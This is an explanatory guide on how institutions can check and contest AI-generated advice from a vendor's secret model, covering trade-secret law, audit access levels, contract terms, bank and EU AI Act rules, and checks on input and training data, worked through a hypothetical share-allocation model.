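# How to check and challenge AI-generated advice when the model is a trade secret

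## What is kept secret, and what can be checked anyway

AI-generated advice is a recommendation, score or opinion that a model produces for a person or institution that then makes the decision. Banks, hospitals, law firms, company boards and public bodies all use such advice. The company behind the model often keeps its code, training data and weights (the numbers the model learned in training and now calculates with) secret, and trade-secret law protects that secrecy. People who rely on the advice or are affected by it then cannot inspect the model. They can still check much of what makes the advice good or bad by looking at the facts someone entered into the model and at what happened to the people who followed its advice.

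The vendor is the company that builds or supplies the model. The institution is the organisation that uses the model's advice in its own work (the "deployer" in the EU AI Act). The adviser is the employee who passes the advice on or overrules it, and the affected person is the client, patient, applicant or defendant the advice is about.

A hypothetical advisory firm licenses a model that recommends what percentage of each retail client's savings to hold in shares. The firm issues 20,000 recommendations a year. For each one, an adviser enters the client's age, income, savings, planned retirement date and answers to a questionnaire about losses. One client is 61, has €90,000 saved and plans to stop work in four years, and the model recommends 70 percent in shares. When the client asks why, the adviser does not know, and the firm's licence gives it no right to see the vendor's code, weights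 or training data.

### The legal test for a trade secret

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), information that someone calls a trade secret qualifies as one only if it meets all three requirements in Article 2(1).

The information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it. The test applies to the information as a whole or to the exact way its parts fit together. So if a vendor trains a model on share prices that anyone can download, its choice of prices and the way it cleaned them can still be secret.

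The information must also have commercial value because it is secret. Under the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, this value can be actual or potential, and likely harm to the holder's business interests or ability to compete is a sign of it. Trivial information is excluded. The person lawfully in control of the information must also have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Locked-down servers and confidentiality agreements with staff would normally be enough. A vendor that printed its list of inputs in a sales brochure would struggle to claim the list as a trade secret.

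American federal law defines a trade secret in nearly the same way, in section 1839 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Definitions* (2021). The definition covers many kinds of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic and engineering information, including formulas, methods, programs and codes. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Before a 2016 amendment, the test was whether "the public" generally knew the information or could readily find it out, which made it easier to pass off common knowledge within a trade as a secret. *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States,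 notes that a combination of information can qualify. In a criminal case, the government must prove that the owner took reasonable measures, but need not prove that the secret never got out.

The burden of proof can decide a trade secret dispute. In July 2026, a split Ninth Circuit panel overturned a $40 million verdict because the jury instructions had wrongly required the defendant to prove that the claimed secrets could be lawfully discovered or reverse engineered, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*. The case was a dispute between two companies over know-how, which is quite different from a client asking about savings, but it is a useful precedent against anyone who treats calling something a trade secret as proof that it is one.

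Neither law forbids studying a product. The American definition of "improper means" excludes reverse engineering. Article 3 of the European Union directive lets the lawful holder of a product observe, study and test it, unless a valid duty, such as a contract term, limits that. It is not obvious from the text whether a model that runs only on the vendor's servers counts as a product in the firm's possession, so the licence may matter more than the statute. A firm that checks the quality of the advice it receives is not trying to obtain the secret.

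### Which parts of a model qualify

Applied to the share model, the definition covers some things comfortably and others badly.

| Material | Who normally holds it | Does the definition fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and source code | Vendor | Usually |
| How heavily each input counts | Vendor | Usually, unless the vendor has published it |
| Selection and cleaning of training data | Vendor | Often, even where the raw data are public |
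| Error rate among the firm's own clients | Firm | Doubtful |
| Spread of recommendations across age groups | Firm | Doubtful |
| The client's own data | Firm and client | Not as a ground for refusing the client |

Suppose that senior advisers at the firm review a sample of files and judge one recommendation in twelve unsuitable. The firm produced that error rate from its own files and its own advisers' judgement. This counts against any claim that the rate is the vendor's trade secret, because the definition depends on who lawfully controls the information. The vendor could argue that disclosure would hurt its sales, and the recitals do mention harm to business interests. A confidentiality clause in the licence might also stop the firm from publishing the figure, but that would be a contractual obligation and would not make the figure the vendor's trade secret.

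Clients have firmer rights to their own data. The European Union directive does not affect people's rights to see their personal data and correct errors in it. It also preserves any rule that requires companies to disclose secrets to the public or to authorities in the public interest. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a credit-scoring company claimed a trade secret against the woman it had scored, and the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that such a claim cannot justify refusing all information.

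Performance figures can provide strong evidence of a problem even when a model's code is secret. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, a June 2026 essay by Ignacio Cofone, describes nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after an acute illness. A US Senate investigation found that the insurer's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool went live. According to the lawsuit against the company, roughly nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but fewer than one patient in five hundred appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to fewer than 200 appeals and perhaps 180 reversals, leaving about 99,800 denials untested. The reversal rate is not the error rate for all denials, since the patients who appealed probably had stronger cases. But it was reason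 enough to investigate, and the company had both the appeal and reversal rates in its own records.

### Three reasons why a model is opaque

Secrecy is only one reason why people cannot see how a model reached its answer. Cofone, who teaches law at Oxford, distinguishes deliberate secrecy from a literacy gap and from technical complexity. In a literacy gap, the knowledge exists, but the people affected and their lawyers lack the training to use it. Technical complexity means that even the engineers who built a large model often cannot say why a particular input led to a particular output.

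The client who asks about the 70 percent could run into all of these problems. The vendor will not tell the firm how heavily the retirement date counts. Disclosure would solve that. Suppose the vendor then sends a sixty-page validation report full of statistics. The adviser cannot follow it and needs a statistician's help rather than more pages. When asked why the model gave 70 and not 55, the vendor's engineers do not know, and publishing every weight would do little to answer that question.

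Even when a model is too complex to explain fully, its engineers can still describe what data went in, how they tested it and how often it went wrong. It is therefore worth making a vendor say which kind of opacity it is claiming. "Too complex" may be a fair answer to a question about one client's percentage, but not to one about how the percentages vary with age, which takes only counting to answer. Cofone's title goes further than his evidence supports, since most of that evidence comes from one litigated case. Distinguishing the kinds of opacity is still useful, even if the black box is a choice less often than "usually".

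### The case for secrecy

Vendors have reasons to keep their models secret. According to the recitals of the European Union directive, businesses invest in know-how to earn a return, and a rival who copies the result gets the rewards of being first without having paid for them. Secrecy also can't be restored once a secret is published. AI companies rely heavily on trade secret protection, and lawyers cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (October 2026) attribute the popularity of such lawsuits partly to the scarcity of other intellectual property protection for AI.

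American courts are now considering how far this argument extends. California requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) describes the January 2026 challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI, which argued that developers spend significant time and money finding good data and that the law would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection. In March a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continues, but did not rule that it is valid. The order, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), faulted the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. An appeals court heard xAI on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force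 AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Whatever the outcome, the judge's objection is useful against other secrecy claims. A vendor that wants to withhold something should be able to name the item and say what harm its release would do.

Forcing AI companies to open up their technology and datasets can also create security and privacy risks, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024). Training data may contain other people's records, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the vendor's safeguards.

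The risk of copying is a strong reason to withhold a model's weights from rival vendors, but a much weaker reason to withhold a test report from a firm that has signed a confidentiality agreement.

### When the gaming argument holds

Vendors and institutions also argue that disclosure invites gaming, because people who know how a model scores them will change their behaviour to get a result they do not deserve. Cofone replies that this can happen only if the criterion is something people can easily change, and changing it does not improve their real position. If a lender rewards years of punctual payment, a borrower who starts to pay on time has become a better risk and has not gamed the model. These conditions imply that the criterion must also be only loosely tied to what the institution cares about, since when the two are closely linked, it is hard to fake one without acquiring the other.

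At the advisory firm, most disclosures do not meet these conditions. Clients cannot change their age, the vendor's choice of training data or last year's error rate. The exception is the scoring of the questionnaire. If it were disclosed, a client who is keen on shares, or an adviser who earns more when clients buy them, could learn which answers about losses raise the percentage. Ticking a different box is easy and does not make the client any better able to bear a loss. The vendor therefore has a fair reason to keep the scoring from clients and advisers, but little reason to keep it from the firm's compliance department. Secrecy also means that a client who misreads a question will not notice that the mistake changed the result.

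### Levels of access

How much a checker can do depends on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines the terms that most of the debate now uses. With black-box access, a checker can only design inputs, send them to a model and analyse the outputs. Anyone who types a query into Google Search or ChatGPT has this access, as Cen and Alur point out, and the vendor's algorithm and data stay secret.

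White-box access is full access to a model's weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes on its way to an answer) and its gradients (which measure how the output would shift if a weight or an input changed slightly). It includes the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access covers the many levels between black-box and white-box, such as seeing the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs. Outside-the-box access means access to material around the model, including training data, documentation, source code, deployment details and the results of the vendor's own tests.

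More access of one kind does not provide the other kinds. An expert with all the share model's weights could analyse it in detail and still not know which years of market history the vendor had trained it on, or what the vendor's internal tests had found. A firm might learn both from the right documents without having access to the weights.

The client in the example sees only one set of inputs and one percentage, which is less than black-box access. The adviser sees more outputs, but only for the clients who happen to come in. The firm has black-box access if its licence lets it run made-up clients through the model, and it should check this before signing. Researchers disagree about how much access a full audit needs, but the firm can do a lot of checking without settling that question.

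### Questions that need no internals

Even when the model is a trade secret, the facts entered into it can be checked, because the firm has the file and the client knows their own circumstances. If the adviser typed 2040 as the retirement year when the client had said 2030, that mistake alone may explain the 70 percent.

A person can check whether this recommendation is plausible without knowing how the model arrived at it. Seventy percent of €90,000 is €63,000. If shares fell by 40 percent, the client would lose €25,200, more than a quarter of the savings, with four working years left to make up the loss. Someone who knows the client's pension and debts can judge whether the client could bear that.

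The firm can check how the model behaves over many cases. A single odd percentage may be a fluke, but with 20,000 cases a year the firm can see whether people close to retirement regularly get the same advice as people of thirty. With query access, it can also submit the same client's details twice, with one answer changed, to see whether the advice changes.

The firm has to answer for the percentage because it had its adviser use a model built by a vendor who has never met the client. It has to name a person who has the authority to overrule the percentage and can explain to the client any decision to let it stand.

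## What to obtain from the vendor before relying on the model

The firm has the most bargaining power before it signs the licence, while the vendor still wants the sale. Once advisers use the share model every day, the firm can count only on what the contract promises. Before signing, it should estimate how much harm a wrong recommendation could do, work out what information it would need to catch one, and require that information in the contract. If the vendor refuses something that matters, the firm should restrict its use of the model or not buy it.

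### Classifying the use by consequence

In a November 2026 framework for its examiners, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, pointed out that a simple rules-based program with the power to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts (OCC, 2026). Examiners can look at what happens if the system fails and how much of the decision the bank has handed over to it, rather than how advanced it is. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, also lists the effect on customers and whether the bank can reverse the decision. The OCC now calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order.

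The effects of a bad recommendation are harder to reverse for some clients than for others. A 30-year-old who gets a bad percentage has decades to recover from a crash, while the 61-year-old client has only four working years left. The firm could sensibly treat these as two uses of the same model and demand more evidence for clients close to retirement. Scale also matters, because even a small error would be expensive if it always went the same way. If every client had €90,000, a year's 20,000 recommendations would cover €1.8 billion of savings. If the same vendor also sold software that summarised client meetings, the firm could buy it with much less evidence, as long as nobody used the summaries to set the percentage.

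### What to put in the contract

The vendor should first state which clients and decisions the model is for, and where the firm should not use it. There is no good substitute for this statement, and it gives away no secret, since a vendor has to tell customers what its product does. If the statement excluded people who will need their money within five years, the adviser would know not to rely on the 70 percent for the client of 61, without analyzing the model. The statement would also help that client in a later complaint.

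Test results are more useful when the vendor breaks them down by subgroup, here by age, savings and years to retirement. The firm needs to know how many people were in each group and what the vendor counted as an error. It can later compare these figures with its own results. A vendor that worries about rivals seeing the figures can supply them under a confidentiality agreement. If the vendor never ran the breakdown, the firm can accept an independent expert's test on cases similar to those of its own clients.

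Vendors are usually less willing to list the model's known failures. Advisers can use this list to see which recommendations to check most carefully, and in a dispute it shows what the vendor knew at the time of sale. If some entries could help people game the questionnaire, the compliance department could keep the full list and give advisers a shorter version that leaves out the exploitable details, with warnings such as "unreliable for clients with irregular income".

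Notice of version changes matters most when the model runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor can replace it without anyone at the firm noticing. The contract should require a version number on every output, advance notice of each change and a plain description of how the recommendations will differ. The vendor can provide all of this without handing over code. Ideally, the firm could also stay on the old version until it has tested the new one. If the vendor cannot run two versions, the firm should at least be able to test the new one on a fixed set of made-up clients before advisers use it, because its earlier test results may no longer apply.

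For the query tests described later, the firm needs a test environment, which is a copy of the live model that it can send invented client profiles without creating real recommendations. The vendor may reasonably object that a rival with unlimited queries could use the answers to train an imitation. A daily limit on queries and a ban on training with the outputs deal with most of that risk, and a few thousand queries are enough for many tests. If the vendor still refuses, its staff could run the firm's cases while someone from the firm watches.

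To reconstruct a recommendation, the firm needs a log of the inputs the model received, the output, the time, the model version and any change the adviser made. The vendor may also log intermediate calculations, but the firm can do without these, and they could expose the vendor's method. If the vendor will not supply any logs, the firm can record everything it sends to the model and receives back. The EU AI Act generally requires institutions that use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is far too short for retirement advice, where a client may discover a bad recommendation years later.

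Audit rights let the firm check claims that it cannot test from outside, such as whether the vendor ran the tests in its report. Vendors are unlikely to give customers free access to their source code, and few customers would learn much from it. Instead, an independent auditor whom both sides accept can examine the material and report only the findings. The firm can also accept an existing audit report from the vendor if it is recent and covers the version the firm will use and the claim it needs checked.

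The firm also needs permission to show material to a regulator or court. Without it, the firm could breach its contract by producing documents that prove the advice was wrong. That permission should also cover sharing material with the firm's own lawyers and experts. Vendors can reasonably ask for notice first, so that they can mark secret passages or ask a judge to restrict access, but the firm should not accept a complete ban on disclosure.

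Finally, the vendor should promise to warn the firm promptly about any fault that could affect the firm's clients, including faults found by other customers. At 20,000 recommendations a year, a month's delay means about 1,700 more recommendations from a faulty model. The vendor can describe the symptoms and the affected versions without naming other customers or explaining the code. If it is still investigating, an early alert with only the dates and versions would let the firm pause using the model and identify the clients involved.

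These terms matter more because the vendor is unlikely to pay for all the damage. According to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, vendor contracts cap liability at twelve months of fees. If the firm pays €100,000 a year and a fault costs 1,000 clients €500 each, the cap leaves €400,000 of the €500,000 loss uncovered.

If the vendor withholds an item, the firm should identify which use depended on it. A vendor with no results for people over 60 might still have good evidence for younger clients. The firm could then block the model for older clients and have advisers work out those percentages themselves. But if the vendor will not give notice of version changes, an unannounced change could affect any client, and the firm has a strong reason to reject the model.

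### What American bank supervisors recommend

American banks have dealt with secret vendor models for years, and their supervisors have published guidance on how to manage them. The guidance does not apply to the advisory firm, but the firm can borrow from it. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued new guidance, known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's cover letter of that number, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7.

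The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* acknowledges that a bank might not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology. Even then, sound practice includes understanding the model's design, the data used to develop it and how well it performs. The bank's own staff or outside experts can validate the model by checking whether it works as expected and where its limits lie.

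Validation generally comes before first use. A bank that cannot wait can limit what it uses the model for or monitor it more closely, and should inform the relevant people of the model's limitations. Monitoring continues while the model is in use, since a model that worked well last year may do badly when clients or markets change. The agencies also recommend outcomes analysis, which compares a model's past outputs with what later happened.

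The guidance also describes "effective challenge", in which objective experts criticise a model and get problems fixed. The experts need enough knowledge, independence and standing in the organisation to bring about a change. The requirement for standing is hard to meet with a vendor's model, because even the firm's most senior statistician cannot alter the share model. She can only change how the firm uses it, unless the contract lets the firm reject an update or demand a correction.

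Much of this is voluntary. Supervisors will not criticize banks merely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to matter to smaller banks only if they are unusually exposed to model risk. The "voluntary" label warrants some caution because the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that the 2011 guidance was legally a rule despite its name, as American Banker noted.

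The older guidance, from the OCC (2011), was more useful to someone negotiating a contract. It set out what banks should demand from vendors. It also advised banks that could not see the code to rely more on comparisons with other models and on changing the inputs to see how the outputs move.

| Subject | Vendor passage in 2011 | Vendor passage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the vendor built the model | Banks should require evidence from the vendor | Banks should understand the design and development data |
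| Test results | Vendors should provide them | Banks should understand the model's performance |
| Limitations | Vendors should state them clearly | No specific demand on vendors |
| Fit with the bank's own situation | Banks should check whether the development data represent it | Banks should check that the model remains fit for purpose |
| Performance after the sale | Vendors should monitor it and tell clients; banks should also use their own outcomes | Banks should monitor it and analyse outcomes |
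| Loss of the vendor | Banks should have a contingency plan | Not mentioned |

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls the new approach to vendor models "a lighter touch". It notes that the agencies also dropped the fixed schedule for validation, and it advises banks that depend heavily on vendors to think carefully about the missing contingency plans. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) records that the agency has withdrawn the 2011 text. A bank can no longer tell a reluctant vendor that its supervisor expects these items, but it can still ask for them all.

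### The gap for generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to apply their general risk controls.

Suppose a large bank licensed the share model. The guidance would cover it if it were an ordinary statistical model, but not if the vendor replaced it with a large language model that wrote "70 percent" into a letter, even though the client would face the same loss. The type of technology is a poor way to decide how carefully to check advice about the client's savings.

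Critics objected to removing the 2011 framework without a replacement. One critical opinion article in American Banker accepted that the framework suited large language models badly and that applying it rigidly had slowed careful adoption. It also warned that when several agents work in a chain, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and nobody may be clearly responsible for the result. Another American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, was more charitable about the exclusion, arguing that a fixed framework could not keep up with the technology, which banks still had to govern. Both articles leave a bank responsible for the tool it buys, but neither lists documents for its purchasing department to request.

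Supervisors have since begun to address the gap. The Daily Record (2026) reported that by June 2026 regulators had signalled closer scrutiny of banks' AI use, and the three agencies had been planning a formal request for information since April. The OCC framework from November deals mainly with the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It lists questions for examiners to consider but sets no new expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster points out. Before deploying a system and after a material change, a bank may document what the system is for, what it is not for and when a person should review or suspend it. This resembles the statement of intended use in the share model's contract.

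States, which supervise about 79 percent of American banks, are also acting. Their supervisors' umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). This could matter a good deal to smaller banks, which the $30 billion threshold mostly leaves out. The federal agencies excluded agentic AI, and state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Harker argued that examiners already have some of the tools they need (2026, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*).

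One such tool is the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), which covers all the banks they supervise and every stage of a relationship with an outside supplier. The vendor of a generative model is an outside supplier, so the exclusion of generative models from SR 26-2 is a weak reason to skip the checks before signing.

### What the EU AI Act makes vendors provide

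The EU AI Act puts duties on vendors, which it calls providers, but the duties most useful to a buyer apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as judging people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants and assessing claims to public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. Investment advice is not on the Annex III list, so the share model is probably not high-risk. The firm would have to negotiate for information that a bank buying a credit-scoring model will eventually get by law. The firm could copy the relevant article into its contract.

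Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the vendor of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose and expected level of accuracy, including circumstances that could reduce it. The instructions must also describe known or foreseeable risks, planned changes to the system, the measures that allow people to oversee it and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. The vendor must provide information about the training data and about how well the system works for particular groups only "when appropriate". A vendor might argue that a breakdown by age was not appropriate, so it is safer to require one in the contract. Article 13 does not give the institution a test environment or a right to audit the vendor.

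Authorities can see much more, including the technical documentation described in Annex IV, which the vendor must prepare before selling a high-risk system. It covers the system's general logic and main design choices, how the vendor obtained and prepared the training data, and how the vendor manages risks. It also includes dated and signed test reports. The Act gives the institution no right to see this file. Under Article 78, authorities that receive it must protect trade secrets, including source code, and may ask only for what they strictly need.

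The buyer can still make use of the file by asking the vendor to confirm in writing that the documentation covers the version on sale, and to share the test reports under a confidentiality agreement. A vendor that must have a signed report ready for an authority can hardly object that writing one is too much work. Bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation they need for their work through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* clarified that route in July 2026.

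The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 13. They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for those under Annex I. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows the earlier dates. The European Union blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

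A system that is already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. One lawful sale before that date also exempts later sales of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring model in 2028 and have no right to Article 13 instructions, because the vendor sold the first copy in 2027. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For other systems, the version history helps determine whether the law applies, which is another reason to insist on notice of changes. A vendor that wants to keep the exemption has an incentive to describe a major redesign as maintenance.

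Sometimes the vendor lacks information such as test results because it built its product on another company's model. Under Article 25(4) of the Act, a company that makes a high-risk system generally needs a written agreement with its component suppliers that covers the information and technical access the company needs to comply. The July regulation added fines for breaking this rule. An institution should ask who supplied the underlying model and whether the vendor has such an agreement.

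### Documents for the wrong version

Even a complete set of vendor documents may be of little use if it covers a different version of the model from the one the firm uses. Suppose the vendor supplies a careful validation report on version 3 of the share model, but the advisers use version 4. The report may be accurate for version 3, but if the vendor retrained the model on newer market data for version 4, the reported error rates might no longer hold and the list of known failures could be out of date.

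The version number on the report should match the one on the outputs, and the firm should check this on the day it signs and again on the day it goes live. The OCC wanted banks to review the evidence behind a model again whenever the model changed materially. Vendors and customers may disagree about what is material, so the firm could define it by results. For the share model, any update that moves the recommendation for one of the firm's fixed test clients by more than, say, five percentage points would require new test results.

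### Tests on somebody else's clients

A model can pass the vendor's tests because the people in them differ from the firm's clients. Imagine that the vendor tested the share model on users of a savings app, of whom only 5 percent were over 60. A panel of advisers judged 3 percent of the recommendations unsuitable for younger users and 19 percent unsuitable for those over 60. The overall rate is then

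0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 19% = 3.8%.

At the firm, a third of clients are over 60. If the rates within each age group stay the same, the firm should expect

2/3 × 3% + 1/3 × 19% ≈ 8.3%.

That is one recommendation in twelve, the same rate the firm's senior advisers found in their sample of files. Over a year it comes to about 1,670 unsuitable recommendations, compared with the 760 expected from the vendor's headline figure. The vendor did not lie, but the firm would have needed the breakdown by age to see the problem before it bought the model.

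The size of each group also matters. If the vendor's test included only 100 people over 60, then 19 unsuitable recommendations would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 12 to 28 percent. The firm would know that the model had a problem with older clients, but not how big the problem was. Even a large group may differ from the firm's own clients in other ways, such as having generous pensions. This is why the OCC told banks to find out which data a vendor had used, assess how well those data represented the bank's situation, and keep monitoring the model using the bank's own outcomes.

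### Audit rights that the licence cancels

The firm's contract might include an annual audit and a test environment, but the vendor's standard licence terms could forbid customers to benchmark or analyse the model and classify every output as the vendor's confidential information. If the standard terms also override the signed contract in a conflict, the firm could breach its licence by running a test, and again by showing the results to its regulator. The European Union's trade secrets directive might not protect the firm, because a valid contract can limit its right to study the product.

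Vendors often publish their standard terms on a website and may reserve the right to change them. The contract should give the firm's negotiated rights priority over those terms, including later versions, and exempt testing for quality or legal compliance from any ban on benchmarking. It should also cover subcontractors, because an audit clause that binds only the vendor is not much use if another company hosts the model and keeps the records.

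The firm can test its rights before any client depends on the model. It could run a dozen invented clients through the test environment and ask the vendor for the log of one. If the vendor's support staff refuse, or have never heard of the clause, the firm can still delay the launch.

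## Checking the data behind the advice

A share model that works as its vendor intended will still give the 61-year-old client bad advice if someone typed in the wrong retirement year. It can also give bad advice from accurate facts if the vendor trained it on people unlike the client. Different people hold the client's details and the training data, so the firm should first work out which it needs to check.

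Training data are the examples the vendor used to build the model. Case data are the details about this client that the adviser or the firm's software entered into the model. Inferred or bought data are guesses and facts about the client that did not come from the client or the firm, such as household wealth estimated from a postcode.

| Data | Who can check it | How, while the model stays secret |
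|---|---|---|
| Training data | The vendor or an independent auditor; the firm only through documents | Ask for the source, period, population, labels and gaps |
| Case data | The client and the firm | Compare the logged inputs with the original records |
| Inferred or bought data | The client, once someone shows them the values | List each value and its origin, then run the case without it |

### The facts entered about the client

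The firm should start by checking the data the model received, which may differ from what the adviser typed. Software between the screen and the model can replace a blank field with a zero or an average, or read a monthly income as a yearly one. A printout of the adviser's form will not show these changes, so the firm needs the logged inputs for that recommendation.

A chatbot's inputs also include its instructions and any documents the system looked up before answering. The institution should log those documents, because the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) does not require AI companies to include them in the summaries they must publish.

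The adviser then compares each input with a source record, such as a payslip, a pension statement or the signed questionnaire. In the example, the retirement year is 2040 in the log but 2030 in the meeting notes. The adviser also needs to know who collected each value and when. Savings of €90,000 may have been correct in January and wrong by June, after the client paid for a new roof. A questionnaire that a previous adviser filled in by phone three years ago deserves less trust than one the client signed last week. If nobody knows where a value came from, the adviser should ask the client again.

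The firm should correct a mistake in the system where it first arose, because an overnight import could otherwise restore the old value. It should then rerun the case on the same model version, changing only the corrected input. If the recommendation falls from 70 percent to 45, the wrong year accounted for 25 percentage points, and the adviser can tell the client so without knowing the model's weights. If it falls only to 69, the firm has to look for another explanation. If the vendor has replaced the model version in the meantime, the firm should run both the old and the corrected inputs on the new version to separate the effect of the correction from that of the update.

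Accurate inputs do not make 45 percent suitable. They only rule out one cause of bad advice.

One wrong year is also a reason to look for others. In a few minutes, a compliance officer can list every client with a recorded retirement age above 75. Mistakes that look plausible are harder to find, so the firm should check a random sample of files. If six of 200 files contain a mistake that matters, the firm should expect about 600 such mistakes among its 20,000 recommendations a year. With a sample that small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 200 to 1,300, but even 200 would justify redesigning the form.

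### Facts that nobody asked the client for

Some vendors add their own data. The share model might receive an estimate of the client's wealth from a data broker, or a "risk appetite" score that another model calculated from browsing habits. The client is the best person to spot errors in these values but usually does not know they exist. The adviser may not know either, if the vendor's system adds them after the firm sends its inputs.

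The firm should have the vendor list every value about a client that the firm did not supply, with its source, its date and whether it was measured or estimated. The vendor can do this without revealing how it makes its estimates. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, clients in the European Union can see and correct their personal data, and can ask where it came from if they did not supply it themselves.

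An estimate is hard to correct because the vendor can reply that €300,000 was a fair guess for that postcode. Replacing the estimate with the client's actual wealth and running the case again works better. If the recommendation drops from 70 to 50 percent, the estimate affected the advice, and the firm should ask the vendor to turn off estimation for clients whose wealth the firm already knows.

Requests for personal data have been less useful for learning about training data. Researchers at two Californian universities sent such requests to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and none of the replies addressed the question about training data, according to the Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*. A developer may not be able to search a huge collection of web pages for one person's data the way a firm can look up a client's file by name.

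### What to ask about training data

Few firms would learn much from the training data. The records of 400,000 past investors would take months to study, and handing them over would expose those people's finances. A vendor can instead state the facts that matter in a couple of pages.

The source is where the records came from. Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that knowing the source helps outsiders judge whether someone could have planted harmful examples in the data, and whether the data included questions later used to test the model, which would inflate its scores. The period matters because data from 2012 to 2021, for example, would give a model that advises on shares mostly rising markets to learn from and no crash as long as that of 2008. The population is the people the records describe, and the firm should compare their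 ages and savings with those of its own clients.

Labels are the answers that the model learned to reproduce, and buyers easily overlook them. If the share model's labels were the percentages that past advisers had recommended, the model learned to imitate those advisers, including any who earned commission on shares. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that a widely used American model for choosing patients for extra care predicted the cost of treatment rather than how ill people were. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the model underestimated how much help Black patients needed. Removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A hospital that had asked what the label was could have questioned it before using the model.

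Finally, the vendor should state the gaps it knows about in its data. The share model's records, for example, might leave out self-employed people, or clients who closed their accounts after a loss.

A datasheet is a document that collects such facts. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the idea in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowing it from the electronics industry, where each component comes with a description of how it performs. The creators of a dataset answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, and what uses it is suited to. A rival who read the share model's datasheet would learn that the vendor had used records from a savings app, but would not get the records or the vendor's rules for cleaning them. Hattingh similarly points out that developers with a secret filtering method can disclose that they filter their data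 without revealing how.

A datasheet's weakness is that the vendor writes it. The firm can make the datasheet part of the contract, so that a false entry is a breach, and ask an auditor to check the entries the firm relies on. The firm may have to insist on getting a datasheet at all. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an earlier survey of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in which only 44.2 percent of the models had a model card, a short description of a model equivalent to a datasheet for data.

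### How 95 percent accuracy becomes 85 percent

Suppose a second firm, which advises mostly retired people, is considering a model that predicts whether a client will have to sell investments early within the next year. The vendor reports that the model was right in 95 percent of test cases. A datasheet adds that only 2 percent of the people in the test were over 75, and that the model was right for just 60 percent of them. Its accuracy for everyone else, *x*, follows from the overall figure:

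0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × *x* = 95%, so *x* ≈ 95.7%.

At this firm, 30 percent of clients are over 75. Weighting the two groups by its own client mix, as with the savings-app results, gives

0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 95.7% ≈ 85%.

For every 1,000 clients, that means 150 wrong predictions instead of 50, and 120 of the 150 would concern people over 75.

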